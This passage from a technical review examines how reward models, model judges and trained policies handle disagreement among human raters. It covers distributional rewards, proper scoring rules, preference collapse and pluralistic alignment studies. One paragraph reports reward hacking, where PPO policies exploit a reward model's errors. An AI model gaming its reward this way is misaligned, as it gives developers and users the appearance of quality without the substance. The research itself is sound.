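μ = τ1 + σz1

With two equations and two unknowns, only one mean and one standard deviation fit. The table gives the solutions for three invented responses, with thresholds at −1 and 1.

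| Response | Raters above low threshold | Raters above high threshold | z1, z2 | Standard deviation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 84% | 16% | 1, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 69% | 31% | 0.5, −0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 93% | 69% | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

X and Y have the same mean, but Y's standard deviation is twice as large because more raters find it either poor or excellent. Doubling X's mean and standard deviation would now change the predicted shares from 84% and 16% to 69% and 31%. One threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation, because a 69% chance of clearing −1 fits both a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean of −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.

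In simulated data, where the threshold labels came from the same distributions as the votes, the method recovered both the means and the spreads. Real datasets have no such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. One version used the scores of a 3B Skywork reward model. Two others used DeepSeek V4 Pro or DeepSeek V4 Flash to grade each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, then took a weighted average that gave the most weight to instruction following and factual correctness. The thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of these scores. The table shows results for models that started from Llama 3.1 8B and measures calibration with the PPE-P Brier score.

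| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench accuracy | MultiPref: PPE-P Brier score | HelpSteer2: RewardBench accuracy | HelpSteer2: PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.234 | 87.1% | 0.248 |
| Mean-and-variance, no thresholds | 78.3% | 0.233 | 88.2% | 0.247 |
| Two thresholds, Skywork | 82.9% | 0.228 | 88.0% | 0.230 |
| Two thresholds, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 0.232 | 88.8% | 0.234 |
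| Two thresholds, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.1% | 0.230 | 87.6% | 0.229 |

Adding thresholds to the mean-and-variance model raised RewardBench accuracy by 2 to 5 points when the model was trained on MultiPref, but made little difference when it was trained on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points and Brier scores improved slightly. With smaller models and half the threshold labels, the method still beat nearly all the alternatives.

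Some of the gain may not come from predicting spread. The Skywork model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench, so models trained on its labels learn from a stronger scorer. This can't explain all of the gain, because DeepSeek V4 Flash scores only 81.7% and the models that learned from it did better. A fair control would train a Bradley–Terry model with no predicted spread on the same quality labels, but Fang and colleagues do not report one.

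A more basic problem is the source of the labels. The solution above needs the share of raters who place a response above each threshold. An automatic scorer gives each response a single score, so its labels contain no disagreement, and the fitted spread partly measures how hard it is to guess the scorer's grade from the text. Fang and colleagues found that thresholds weakened the strong correlation between predicted means and spreads, which is encouraging, but they did not test whether the spreads are wider on pairs that divide raters. A developer could get suitable labels by asking several people whether each response is poor, acceptable or good.

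Developers can also use the spread to choose responses cautiously. Fang and colleagues scored each response by a lower quantile of its distribution, μ + Φ⁻¹(q)σ with q below one half, instead of the mean, and picked the highest-scoring of several responses. With q = 0.25, X scores −0.67. A response with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −1.05, so X wins despite its lower mean. Lower quantiles gave better selections, as graded by UltraRM-13b, a single-score reward model that stood in for true quality. A developer may want this caution, but it penalizes divisive responses even when most people would like them.

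### Diffusion reward models

A normal distribution has one peak, but ratings of a divisive response may have two. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) avoids choosing the distribution's shape in advance. A fixed 8B language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers. Given these numbers, a small second network starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps until a reward remains. The second network learns to do this by predicting the noise added to known ratings. Each run gives one reward, and 32 runs with different starting noise give a distribution.

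Wang and colleagues compared these distributions with the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which range from 0 to 4. They counted a prediction as having several peaks if its samples fell into separate regions of the scale.

| Human ratings of the response | Several peaks, helpfulness | Several peaks, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
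| Some low and some high | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The share of predictions with several peaks rises with disagreement on both qualities, but it is more than a third even where raters nearly agreed. For helpfulness, 24% of responses got both low and high ratings. The published shares imply that this figure is 34% among responses whose prediction has several peaks. Using several peaks as a yes-or-no detector of responses with both low and high ratings gives an AUROC of about 0.62. This is in the same range as the results for split pairs, but it is not directly comparable because it concerns single responses.

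A second test measured how far the predicted distributions were from the actual ratings. The simplest baseline predicted the overall distribution of human ratings for every response. On helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer to the raters than this baseline on all three distance measures. For example, its Wasserstein distance, the average number of points ratings would have to move to match the prediction, was 0.80, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. On correctness, the diffusion model was closer on Wasserstein distance but slightly farther on the other two measures. It therefore learned something specific about individual responses, but not much about how raters disagree on correctness.

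Wang and colleagues also raised accuracy on helpfulness comparisons in one benchmark from 80.8% to 88.1% by dropping the 30% of pairs on which the model was least sure of the winner. They measured uncertainty by how close the predicted chance of winning was to 50%, so this test shows that the model can identify pairs it may get wrong. As the results for reward margins showed, that is different from identifying pairs that divide people.

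Neither Fang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report an AUROC for split pairs, so the only such figures for these four designs are the ones from 2025. Extending the diffusion model to pairs would bring back the problem of correlation. Suppose responses A and B are nearly identical, and half of raters give both a 0 while the other half give both a 4. Everyone would call the pair a tie, but a model that drew the two rewards independently would predict that 25% of raters prefer A, 25% prefer B and 50% call a tie. To avoid this, the network would have to generate both rewards together and learn from people who rated both responses, as HelpSteer2's raters did.

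## Training a judge to state the share of raters on each side

A distributional reward model uses extra network outputs to predict how raters' preferences are distributed. A model judge already writes text, so developers can train it to write the vote share as a number. In 2025, Li and colleagues did this with two small language models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The judge reads a question and two responses, writes out its reasoning if asked to, and then gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that a randomly chosen rater prefers response B.

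### Two training routes

Supervised training needs several human votes on each pair. If seven of ten raters prefer B, the training text ends in 0.7, and ordinary fine-tuning makes the judge more likely to write that text. One variant also trains the judge on reasoning written by a larger model that was given the share.

The reinforcement-learning route needs only one vote per pair. The judge writes 32 answers, and a program reads the number p from each and compares it with the vote y, which is 1 if the rater chose B and 0 if the rater chose A. The main reward uses the Brier score:

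reward = 1 − (p − y)²

An answer without a readable number gets a reward of 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, then makes answers that scored above the average for their pair more likely. Li and colleagues also tried a log reward, the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the rater's choice. They limited that probability to between 0.001 and 0.999 to keep the reward finite.

### Why the true share earns the most

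Suppose a share s of all raters prefers B. The average Brier reward for reporting p is

1 − s(1 − s) − (p − s)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when p equals s. The table gives the average rewards when 60% of raters prefer B.

| Reported share for B | Average Brier reward | Average log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | −0.78 |
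| 1.0 | 0.60 | −2.76 |

Statisticians call a reward with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. A plain reward of 1 for naming the rater's choice is not strictly proper. On this pair, a judge that always named B would earn 0.60 on average, while one that named B 60% of the time would earn 0.52, so training would favour always naming B. *SanSi* (2026), which trains models to put a probability on each option, makes the same point and corrects the plain reward by subtracting the stated probability.

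The log reward penalizes a confident wrong prediction much more than the Brier reward does. If the judge reports 0.99 for B and the rater picks A, the Brier reward falls to 0.02, while the log reward falls to −4.6. The Brier reward worked better on both models, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because log penalties of this size made training unstable.

A single vote doesn't show how raters divide, so the judge can learn a share of 0.6 only from votes on many similar pairs. When its estimate is 0.6, the 60% of votes that push it up balance the 40% that each push it down harder.

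The usual version of GRPO can upset this balance because it divides the rewards for each pair by their standard deviation. When a pair's answers are close together, the updates that raise the report and those that lower it are then about the same size, so the 60% outweigh the 40% until the report nears 1. Li and colleagues do not say whether their version does this. In the four examples they show from their main test set, the Brier-trained judges reported 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.75 where the vote shares were 1.00, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. Four selected examples are weak evidence, but anyone using this method should check whether its reports are more extreme than the votes.

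### What the training improved

The main test used 1,000 pairs with ten votes each. Mean squared error measures the gap between the reported number and the vote share.

| Method | Gemma, squared error | Gemma, calibration error | Qwen, squared error | Qwen, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for a probability | 0.1255 | 0.1183 | 0.1823 | 0.1846 |
| Prompt for reasoning, then a probability | 0.1065 | 0.0869 | 0.1571 | 0.1693 |
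| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 0.1217 | 0.1374 | 0.1840 | 0.2075 |
| Token probabilities of the verdict | 0.1162 | 0.1285 | 0.1775 | 0.2102 |
| Token probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.0839 | 0.0827 | 0.1173 | 0.1529 |
| Supervised tuning | 0.0972 | 0.0972 | 0.1143 | 0.1341 |
| Supervised tuning with reasoning | 0.1033 | 0.1111 | 0.1033 | 0.1095 |
| Reinforcement learning, log reward | 0.0934 | 0.1141 | 0.1192 | 0.1472 |
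| Reinforcement learning, Brier reward | 0.0764 | 0.0879 | 0.0893 | 0.1015 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest squared error on both models, but on Gemma its lead over temperature scaling was only 9%. Temperature scaling beat the other three trained Gemma judges on squared error and all four on calibration error. Training helped more clearly on Qwen, where temperature scaling beat only the log-reward judge on squared error, and only narrowly.

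The calibration figures deserve less weight than the squared errors. Li and colleagues computed them against the majority's choice and skipped ties, which makes a judge that accurately reports the split among raters look underconfident, as Baan and colleagues showed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), which also trains with a calibrated judge, reports calibration error but never uses it to choose between methods, because a constant prediction can have a calibration error of 0.

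Temperature scaling might also have done better with different labels. Suppose raters split 75/25 on each pair in a group, and a judge always gives the majority's choice a margin of 2. A temperature fitted to the votes is 1.82, which gives a prediction of 75%, while one fitted to majority labels shrinks towards 0, which pushes the prediction towards 100%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that calibration on majority-vote labels uses the wrong target for this reason, and *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) defines the loss as the gap to a temperature fitted on human shares. Li and colleagues do not say which labels they used.

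Unlike temperature scaling, training can change which response a judge favours. Training with the Brier reward raised agreement with the majority label from 80.7% to 87.1% on Gemma and from 74.0% to 85.8% on Qwen. The trained Qwen judge also picked the same winner in both response orders on 90% of pairs, compared with 50% to 65% for the untuned prompts. The training data contained every pair in both orders, which probably helped.

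Large errors remained. A squared error of 0.0764 means the predictions were typically off by about 28 percentage points, and sampling noise from having only ten votes explains at most 0.025 of that squared error. In one example, a user asks how to get rid of a rash on the neck. Response A lists five treatments, response B only advises seeing an allergist, and the votes divided 5–5. The untuned Qwen judge predicted a share of 0.15 for B, the supervised one 0.90, the Brier-trained one 0.75 and the log-trained one 0.00.

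### Many single votes or fewer shares

Both methods used 50,000 votes. Supervised tuning had 5,000 pairs with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning had 50,000 pairs with one vote each. Li and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of votes, it is better to collect one vote on each of many pairs. Their Brier results support this, although on Qwen the judge trained with the log reward did worse than both supervised judges.

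The comparison changes both the algorithm and the data, but a further test on Qwen helps to separate their effects. A judge trained with the Brier reward on the 5,000 pairs with ten votes each did better than the untuned prompt but worse than the judge trained on 50,000 single votes. The variety of pairs therefore seems to matter more than the precision of each label, which fits the earlier result that a single vote gives the same expected gradient as a soft label. The team did not try supervised tuning on the 50,000 single votes, so it is still unclear how much reinforcement learning itself contributes.

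### The raters were simulated

All of these votes came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, because few datasets have enough human votes per pair. For each vote, the prompt gave the model one of seven personas. The "everyday user" cast about 40% of the votes. The other six were specialists who cast about 10% each, and each put extra emphasis on either factual precision, safety, tone, brevity, depth or originality. Every persona had to choose A or B.

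The trained judge therefore predicts how one model answers under seven instructions. If a long response loses only the votes of the brevity persona, its share is 90%, because the designers gave that persona a tenth of the votes. No one measured how many people care that much about brevity. Gemini also has no tie option, so when two responses are equally good, their shares depend on whatever else sways its choices.

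Most research on simulated disagreement is discouraging. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, warns that persona simulations are highly sensitive to the prompt and the model, and that language models' judgements compress human disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier work in which models generally predicted poorly where people disagree. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) found that handwritten-digit classifiers trained on human soft labels were uncertain about the same images as people, while those trained on synthetic labels were not. The main evidence in favour is Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models disagree more on texts that divide human coders. But they compared 13 different models, which may vary in ways that one model with seven personas does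 not.

A developer who trains a judge on human votes still has to choose whose votes to use. Jha ran three open-weight judges on samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs and compared their verdicts with the majorities among crowdworkers and among experts. All three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A judge trained to state the share of raters on each side learns the share in one particular pool, and its developer should say which pool.

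### Tests against human votes

Li and colleagues tested their judges against human labels in two ways, neither of which measures vote shares. The first test used PandaLM, which has about 1,000 pairs with three raters each. The Brier-trained Gemma judge matched the majority label on 73.2% of pairs, against 66.5% for GPT-4. On an average that gives equal weight to wins for A, wins for B and ties, the two scored almost the same, with 0.622 for Gemma and 0.618 for GPT-4. The second test used 900 Chatbot Arena prompts to predict how often users preferred one version of Gemma to another. Users preferred it 43.4% of the time, and the closest predictions were about 7 points too low. This win rate is an average over all the prompts, so it cannot show whether the judge gets the share right on any single pair.

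Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained judges on real votes, including human comparisons from MT-Bench. They read the judge's probabilities for A, tie and B from its output tokens and trained the judge to match the human distribution, with some weight on the majority label. To allow for small numbers of votes, they also shifted each human distribution slightly in the direction that increased the judge's loss the most. The table gives the KL divergence from the human distribution on MT-Bench, where lower is better.

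| Judge | Untrained | Majority labels | Human distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.58 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The untrained judges did worse than a constant prediction of one third for each verdict, which would score at most 1.10. Tuning of any kind produced most of the improvement. In a separate check on Qwen, human distributions without the shifting step scored 0.831, nearly the same as the 0.833 for majority labels. This is probably because some MT-Bench pairs have only one vote, so their distribution and majority label are identical. The shifting step softens such labels, so its gain may come more from reducing overconfidence than from information about disagreement.

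Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, leave the judge's weights unchanged and use individual human ratings to learn a small correction to its internal activations at one layer. They compared this method with fine-tuning in the style of Chen and colleagues on 14 sets of ratings, one of which has 8,827 pairs of code responses from HelpSteer3 with three raters per pair. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to a maximum of 0.83, between Qwen2.5-7B's predictions and the human ratings.

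| Method | HelpSteer3 code pairs | HelpSteer2 helpfulness | Mean of 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 0.641 | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.608 | 0.469 | 0.476 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.576 | 0.448 | 0.377 |
| Steering | 0.546 | 0.432 | 0.352 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.519 | 0.417 | 0.338 |

Dirichlet calibration is a more flexible form of rescaling that can also shift probability from one rating to another. On the HelpSteer3 pairs, temperature scaling closed only about a quarter of the gap between the untrained and the fine-tuned judge, so training on human ratings brought improvements that temperature scaling did not. The distances are still large, partly because each pair has only three raters. Even a judge that reported the exact shares would average a distance of about 0.21 on 50/50 pairs with two possible votes. HelpSteer3 also leaves out the pairs with the widest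 disagreement, so this result mostly concerns mild disagreement.

Lyu and colleagues predict the share of raters at each of six grades of preference. This distribution can show how strongly raters disagree, unlike the single number in Li and colleagues' method.

The gains depended on having ratings for the target task. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned judges on one set and tested them on another, the average error was 0.786, compared with 0.450 for judges trained on the target set and 1.096 for untrained judges. Dirichlet calibration, a simpler method, came within 0.011 of its full-data score with only 100 training items on all three sets where they tried it. A developer with few human ratings should probably start with calibration and move to fine-tuning once there are a thousand or more rated items.

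Judges trained this way can also reduce the number of human ratings needed to estimate population averages. Lyu and colleagues combined the steered judge's predictions with human ratings on 10% of the items. On HelpSteer2 and the HelpSteer3 pairs, the resulting estimates were as precise as estimates from 38% to 39% more human ratings.

Some newer models may need less training. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-6 Luna gave its favoured response with the choices of the paper's own researchers. In the 63% of comparisons where the probability was 0.8 or higher, the researchers chose the same response 81% of the time. They agreed with one another on 55% of the comparisons where the judge was least certain and 82% of those where it was most certain. If each researcher had picked the favoured response with the judge's stated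 probability, they would have agreed on 52% and 82% respectively. This is the most direct evidence so far that a judge's stated share can track disagreement between people, but the raters were a few researchers from one team, and the stated probabilities still differed from their choices by about 8 points on average across all levels of confidence.

Li and colleagues' most successful method has not had a comparable test, because they trained and scored it on simulated shares. Researchers could train it on MultiPref, whose 41,844 human votes come close to the 50,000 single votes Li and colleagues used, and count each tie as a vote of 0.5 in the Brier reward. They could then compare the judge's stated shares with the human shares in Infinity-Chat, which has 25 votes per pair. The baseline would be a temperature-scaled judge fitted to the same MultiPref votes.

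## Checking what split pairs do to the trained policy

A policy can almost always write the majority's response even when the scorer used to train it perfectly predicts the share of raters on each side of a pair. Training converts the reward margin between two responses into a ratio of their probabilities. The size of that ratio depends on how strongly the developer penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model.

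### From a margin to a share of responses

As the discussion of policy training explained, the reward margin and the penalty weight τ together set the ideal policy's odds:

odds of A against B after training = odds before training × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / τ)

Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and the reward model is calibrated. The margin is then ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With τ = 1, the trained policy writes A in 60% of the cases where it writes A or B. With τ = 0.1, the exponent is ten times larger, so the odds of A over B rise to about 58 to 1 and A's share rises to 98%.

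| Raters who prefer A | Policy's share of A, τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

With no penalty at all, the ideal policy always writes the response with the highest reward, even if raters divide 51/49.

Dividing every margin by a constant T has the same effect as multiplying τ by T. Temperature scaling therefore changes the trained policy, although it cannot help a detector find split pairs. If a majority-label model gives a 3–1 pair a margin of 3, a policy trained with τ = 1 writes the favoured response 95% of the time. Raising τ to 2.7 lowers this to 75%, the share of raters who preferred that response. But one τ applies to every prompt, so raising it also weakens training on pairs where the raters agreed.

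The formula describes a policy that can represent any set of probabilities and has finished training. Stopping early leaves the policy closer to the starting model. The shares also apply only when the policy samples its responses at random. An application that sets the sampling temperature to 0 gets the same response to a given prompt every time, so its users see only one side, whatever the shares are.

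### Preference collapse

Setting τ to 1 is not enough to preserve a split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the trained policy also depends on how often the starting model writes each response. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A. If the starting model writes A 80% of the time, a calibrated margin raises that to 86%. If it writes A only 20% of the time, the same margin raises that to 27%, so the policy still mostly writes the less popular response. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the starting model does not remove the effect.

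In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the policy virtually ignores one side. This happens when the starting model already writes one response almost exclusively, or when τ is small. They checked the starting models in experiments with Llama-2-7B and the smaller OPT-1.3B by sampling two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's predicted shares were spread much more evenly.

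They suspect length is the cause. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so if each word has a probability of one half, a 60-word response is about 1,000 times less likely than a 50-word one.

This evidence concerns exact wordings, but users care more about the kind of response they get, and a model can word a refusal in thousands of ways. If all refusals have one reward and all compliant answers have another, the formula applies to the two groups as wholes. The starting model may refuse half of the time even though any two wordings have very different probabilities. Lopsided probabilities between single texts therefore do not show that the policy will collapse, so a developer should measure the starting shares of refusals and compliant answers.

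### Rewarding variety instead of penalising distance

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety. The policy then maximises the average of

r(response) − ln(probability of the response)

This average equals a constant minus the KL divergence between the policy and a distribution in which each response's probability is proportional to exp(r), so it is highest when the policy equals that distribution. The distribution does not depend on the starting model, and a calibrated margin of 0.41 between two responses gives odds of 60 to 40. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other term of this kind works, apart from additions that do not change the solution.

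The guarantee covers pairs of exact wordings, not pairs of opinions. Suppose three responses have equal rewards, and two of them state the same opinion in slightly different words. Each response gets a third of the probability, so the policy gives that opinion twice as often as the other, although raters are evenly divided. The policy therefore gives more probability to opinions that people can phrase in more ways.

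The method also severely degraded OPT-1.3B's text, raising its perplexity from about 7 under standard training to 2,344. The model's vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces can form roughly 10^47 strings of ten pieces, nearly all of them nonsense. Without the starting model's influence, only the reward keeps the policy away from the nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore used a compromise that rewards variety only among responses to which the starting model assigns a high enough probability, and keeps the ordinary penalty for the rest.

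The paper measures the mismatch between the policy and the reward model as the KL divergence between their relative preferences for two sampled responses, where 0 is a perfect match. The table shows its results for τ = 1, using the best-matching version of the compromise for each model.

| Model and training | Mismatch | Average length in tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 |
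| Llama-2-7B, compromise | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard | 1.17 | 89 | 6.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, compromise | 0.89 | 241 | 6.78 |

The mismatch fell by about 30% for Llama and 24% for OPT, but it remained large, and responses became more than twice as long. A mismatch of 1.57 is what a policy would have if it always gave a response to which the reward model assigned a 21% probability.

The paper's headline figure for OPT, a 41% improvement, comes from the run with τ = 0.1, where the target was the reward model with its margins multiplied by ten. A policy that matched this target perfectly would write the majority's response 98% of the time on a 60/40 pair. The experiments also cannot show whether the policy matched the division among raters, because they compare the policy only with the reward model, which learned from HH-RLHF, a dataset that records one choice per pair.

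### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern and colleagues train a separate policy on each reward function in their set, and a developer can pick a policy at random for each request, with odds set by the functions' weights. If functions with a combined weight of 60% score A higher, users get A about 60% of the time, even if every policy always gives the response its own function scores higher.

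Halpern and colleagues call a set pairwise calibrated if these weights match the raters' shares on every pair, and they measure the error as the average squared difference. A single ranking can only predict 100% or 0%, so its error on a pair where a share m of raters side with the majority is at least (1 − m)², which is 0.16 for a 60/40 pair and 0.25 for an even split. This minimum applies only to predictions made from the order of the rewards, since one Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% exactly. They focus on order because they expect it to drive the trained policy, which is a fair assumption when τ is small.

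A perfect match could require as many functions as there are raters, but a good one needs few. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the expected error on a pair would be m(1 − m)/k, which is at most 0.01 for 25 raters. The true reward functions are unknown, however. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt with known vote shares. They therefore build the set one model at a time:

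1. Train a reward model on the soft labels.
2. Calculate the remaining error on each pair, which is the vote share minus the set's current prediction.
3. Train another model on those errors and add it to the set.
4. Recalculate the weights of all the models to minimise the error, and repeat from step 2.

On a pair where 60% of raters prefer A, the first model scores A higher, so the set predicts 100% for A, which is 40 points too high. The next model learns to score B higher on that pair, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then match the votes. Two models with these weights can predict only four shares (0%, 40%, 60% and 100%), whereas three with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can predict seven. Each model in the experiments was a frozen Llama-3-8B with one newly trained layer.

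On held-out prompts, sets of two to four models had lower error than any single ranking can achieve on all four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, Reddit TL;DR and PersonalLLM (whose votes come from reward models). The gains tapered off at around six models.

A scorer that predicts 50% for every pair beats the floor, which is the error of the best possible single ranking, wherever the average majority is below 75%. The scorer's error on a pair with majority m is (m − 0.5)², and subtracting this from the floor leaves 0.75 − m.

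| Dataset | Average majority | Error of a constant 50%, compared with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 63% | 0.12 lower |
| HelpSteer2 | 74% | 0.01 lower |
| PersonalLLM | 76% | 0.01 higher |
| Reddit TL;DR | 84% | 0.09 higher |

Two equally weighted reward functions that always contradict each other would give this constant prediction. A set of reward functions can therefore beat the floor by a wide margin on MultiPref without having learned anything about the raters. The Reddit result is the most convincing of the four. A harder baseline would be the shares that a single soft-label Bradley–Terry model predicts from its margins.

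A developer might also worry that the set contains a function with extreme preferences. Halpern and colleagues prove that removing outliers worsens calibration only slightly. But they count a function as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with raters is more than twice that of the best possible function, plus an allowance for calibration error. If the best function disagrees with a random rater 35% of the time, an outlier has to disagree more than 70% of the time.

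### Best-of-N selection and full training

Halpern and colleagues used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training the policies. This method samples N responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. For each of 50 prompts, every function in a set ranked the same 100 responses. The rankings differed, most clearly outside the Reddit data, so the functions would select different responses. Noise in weakly trained models can also make rankings differ. A useful control would be to train the same reward model twice with different random seeds and measure how far the two rankings differ.

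Best-of-N has another limit as a stand-in for reinforcement learning, because it uses only the order of the rewards. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the reward model prefers A, best-of-N returns B only when all N samples are B. With N = 4, that happens about 6% of the time, whether the reward margin is 0.01 or 10. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of the margin, so overconfident rewards can do damage that would not show up under best-of-N.

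The training experiment by Fang and colleagues fits this explanation. They used three 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on MultiPref: a soft-label, a majority-label and a mean-and-variance (Gaussian) model. They trained a small Llama policy against each reward model on 20,000 samples, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. They again used UltraRM-13b scores as a proxy for true quality, measured on the policies' responses to 500 held-out prompts.

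The three reward models did similarly well in best-of-N selection, but in PPO the policies trained on the majority-label and Gaussian models quickly got worse. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy learns to exploit a reward model's errors. The majority-label model had been the more accurate of the two Bradley–Terry models on RewardBench, so benchmark accuracy did not predict which of the two would train the better policy.

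Margin size is a plausible cause, since majority labels produced wider margins than soft labels did and the scale of a Gaussian model's rewards is partly arbitrary. The Gaussian models with two quality thresholds, which fix that scale, remained stable throughout training. A developer could test this explanation by shrinking the majority-label margins to the same average size as the soft-label ones and repeating the PPO run.

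These results support using soft labels to protect general quality. They cannot show whether the policy serves the minority, because UltraRM-13b also gives each response a single score. If raters divide 60/40 and UltraRM-13b scores the majority's response higher, a policy that always writes that response gets the top score.

### An experiment that varied how to handle disagreement

Zhang and colleagues infer that policies will learn to favour one side if their reward models have large margins on split pairs, but they did not train a policy to check. Few studies test this directly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many papers measure how far models' answers are from human values, but few try to match the distribution of a model's outputs to the distribution of those values.

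Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied how they treated disagreement and measured the resulting models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. Raters gave different scores on the five-point scale in about 85% of cases.

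The team then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the policy itself instead of a reward model, using the change in each response's log-probability during training as the reward. In Ali and colleagues' form of DPO, training on each kind of label therefore fits the same margin as it would in a reward model.

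GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change compared with the untrained models.

| Treatment of the ratings | Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | About three ratings per response | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point | One label per response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | One label per response | −0.158 |
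| One rater's score | One label per response | −0.146 |
| Full consensus only | Only responses with identical ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that keeping disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, because keeping every rating gave models about three times as many ratings to learn from, and the consensus rule left only about 260 responses. Comparing averaging with majority voting is cleaner because both produce one label per response, and averaging still did much better.

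Noise may explain that gap better than respect for minority views. If three raters give scores of 1, 2 and 5, no score has a majority and the rule picks one at random, whereas the average rounds to 3. On such items, majority voting is no better than asking one person, which would explain why those two rows have similar results. The paper's comparison of rating scales also supports this explanation. Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198.

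The outcome measure also treats only lower toxicity as better. Male participants tended to rate the responses as less toxic than female participants did, so a model that keeps lowering its toxicity score moves towards the stricter raters. A lower score therefore does not mean that the model represents the disagreement. The team also generated the test responses at temperature 0, which gives one response per prompt, so the test could not show any mix of views in the policy.

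The choice of raters had a smaller effect than the choice of treatment. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on an equal number of men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.

### Measuring the shift in a trained policy

A developer can apply the margin formula in reverse to a finished policy. They sample a few hundred responses to a divisive prompt from both the starting model and the trained policy, at the temperature used in training. They then sort the responses by the choice that divides raters, such as refusing or complying.

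Suppose half of the starting model's responses to a vague prompt ask for clarification, but only 5% of the trained policy's do. The odds against clarifying have risen from 1:1 to 19:1. If τ was 0.1, a margin of 0.1 × ln 19, or 0.29, would explain the whole change. That margin corresponds to 57% of raters preferring an immediate answer, so training can nearly eliminate a type of response that 43% of raters prefer.

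Collecting 25 votes on a few typical pairs then helps locate the cause. If about 57% of raters prefer an immediate answer, the reward model was calibrated and the small penalty weight caused the problem. If 80% of raters prefer to be asked, the reward model favoured the wrong response, and raising τ would only slow the error.

The developer can check whether the minority lost out by asking the same raters to compare responses from the two models, then reporting results separately for those who were in the minority on the original pairs. Separate results are useful because the overall win rate can rise while the minority's win rate falls.

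### When a neutral answer is better

Matching the raters' shares is not always a sensible goal. If users divide 60/40, a policy that samples in those proportions gives a user the answer they prefer only 52% of the time, while always giving the majority's answer does so 60% of the time. Sampling sometimes gives the minority's answer, which suits stories and brainstorming, but it is a poor way to decide whether to refuse a request.

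Halpern and colleagues describe two other ways to use a set of policies. The system can choose the policy that fits the user's stated preference, or it can present several answers, either together or merged into one. Using a stated preference works well for disagreements over length and format, because no single length would satisfy both people who want 50 words and people who want 350.

For highly contested or sensitive questions, Halpern and colleagues think that a neutral answer, or a refusal where necessary, is often safer than mirroring the population's views. But they caution that frequent refusals make a system less useful when people need a thoughtful answer, and that an apparently neutral answer can contain a hidden slant. Raters also disagree about refusals.

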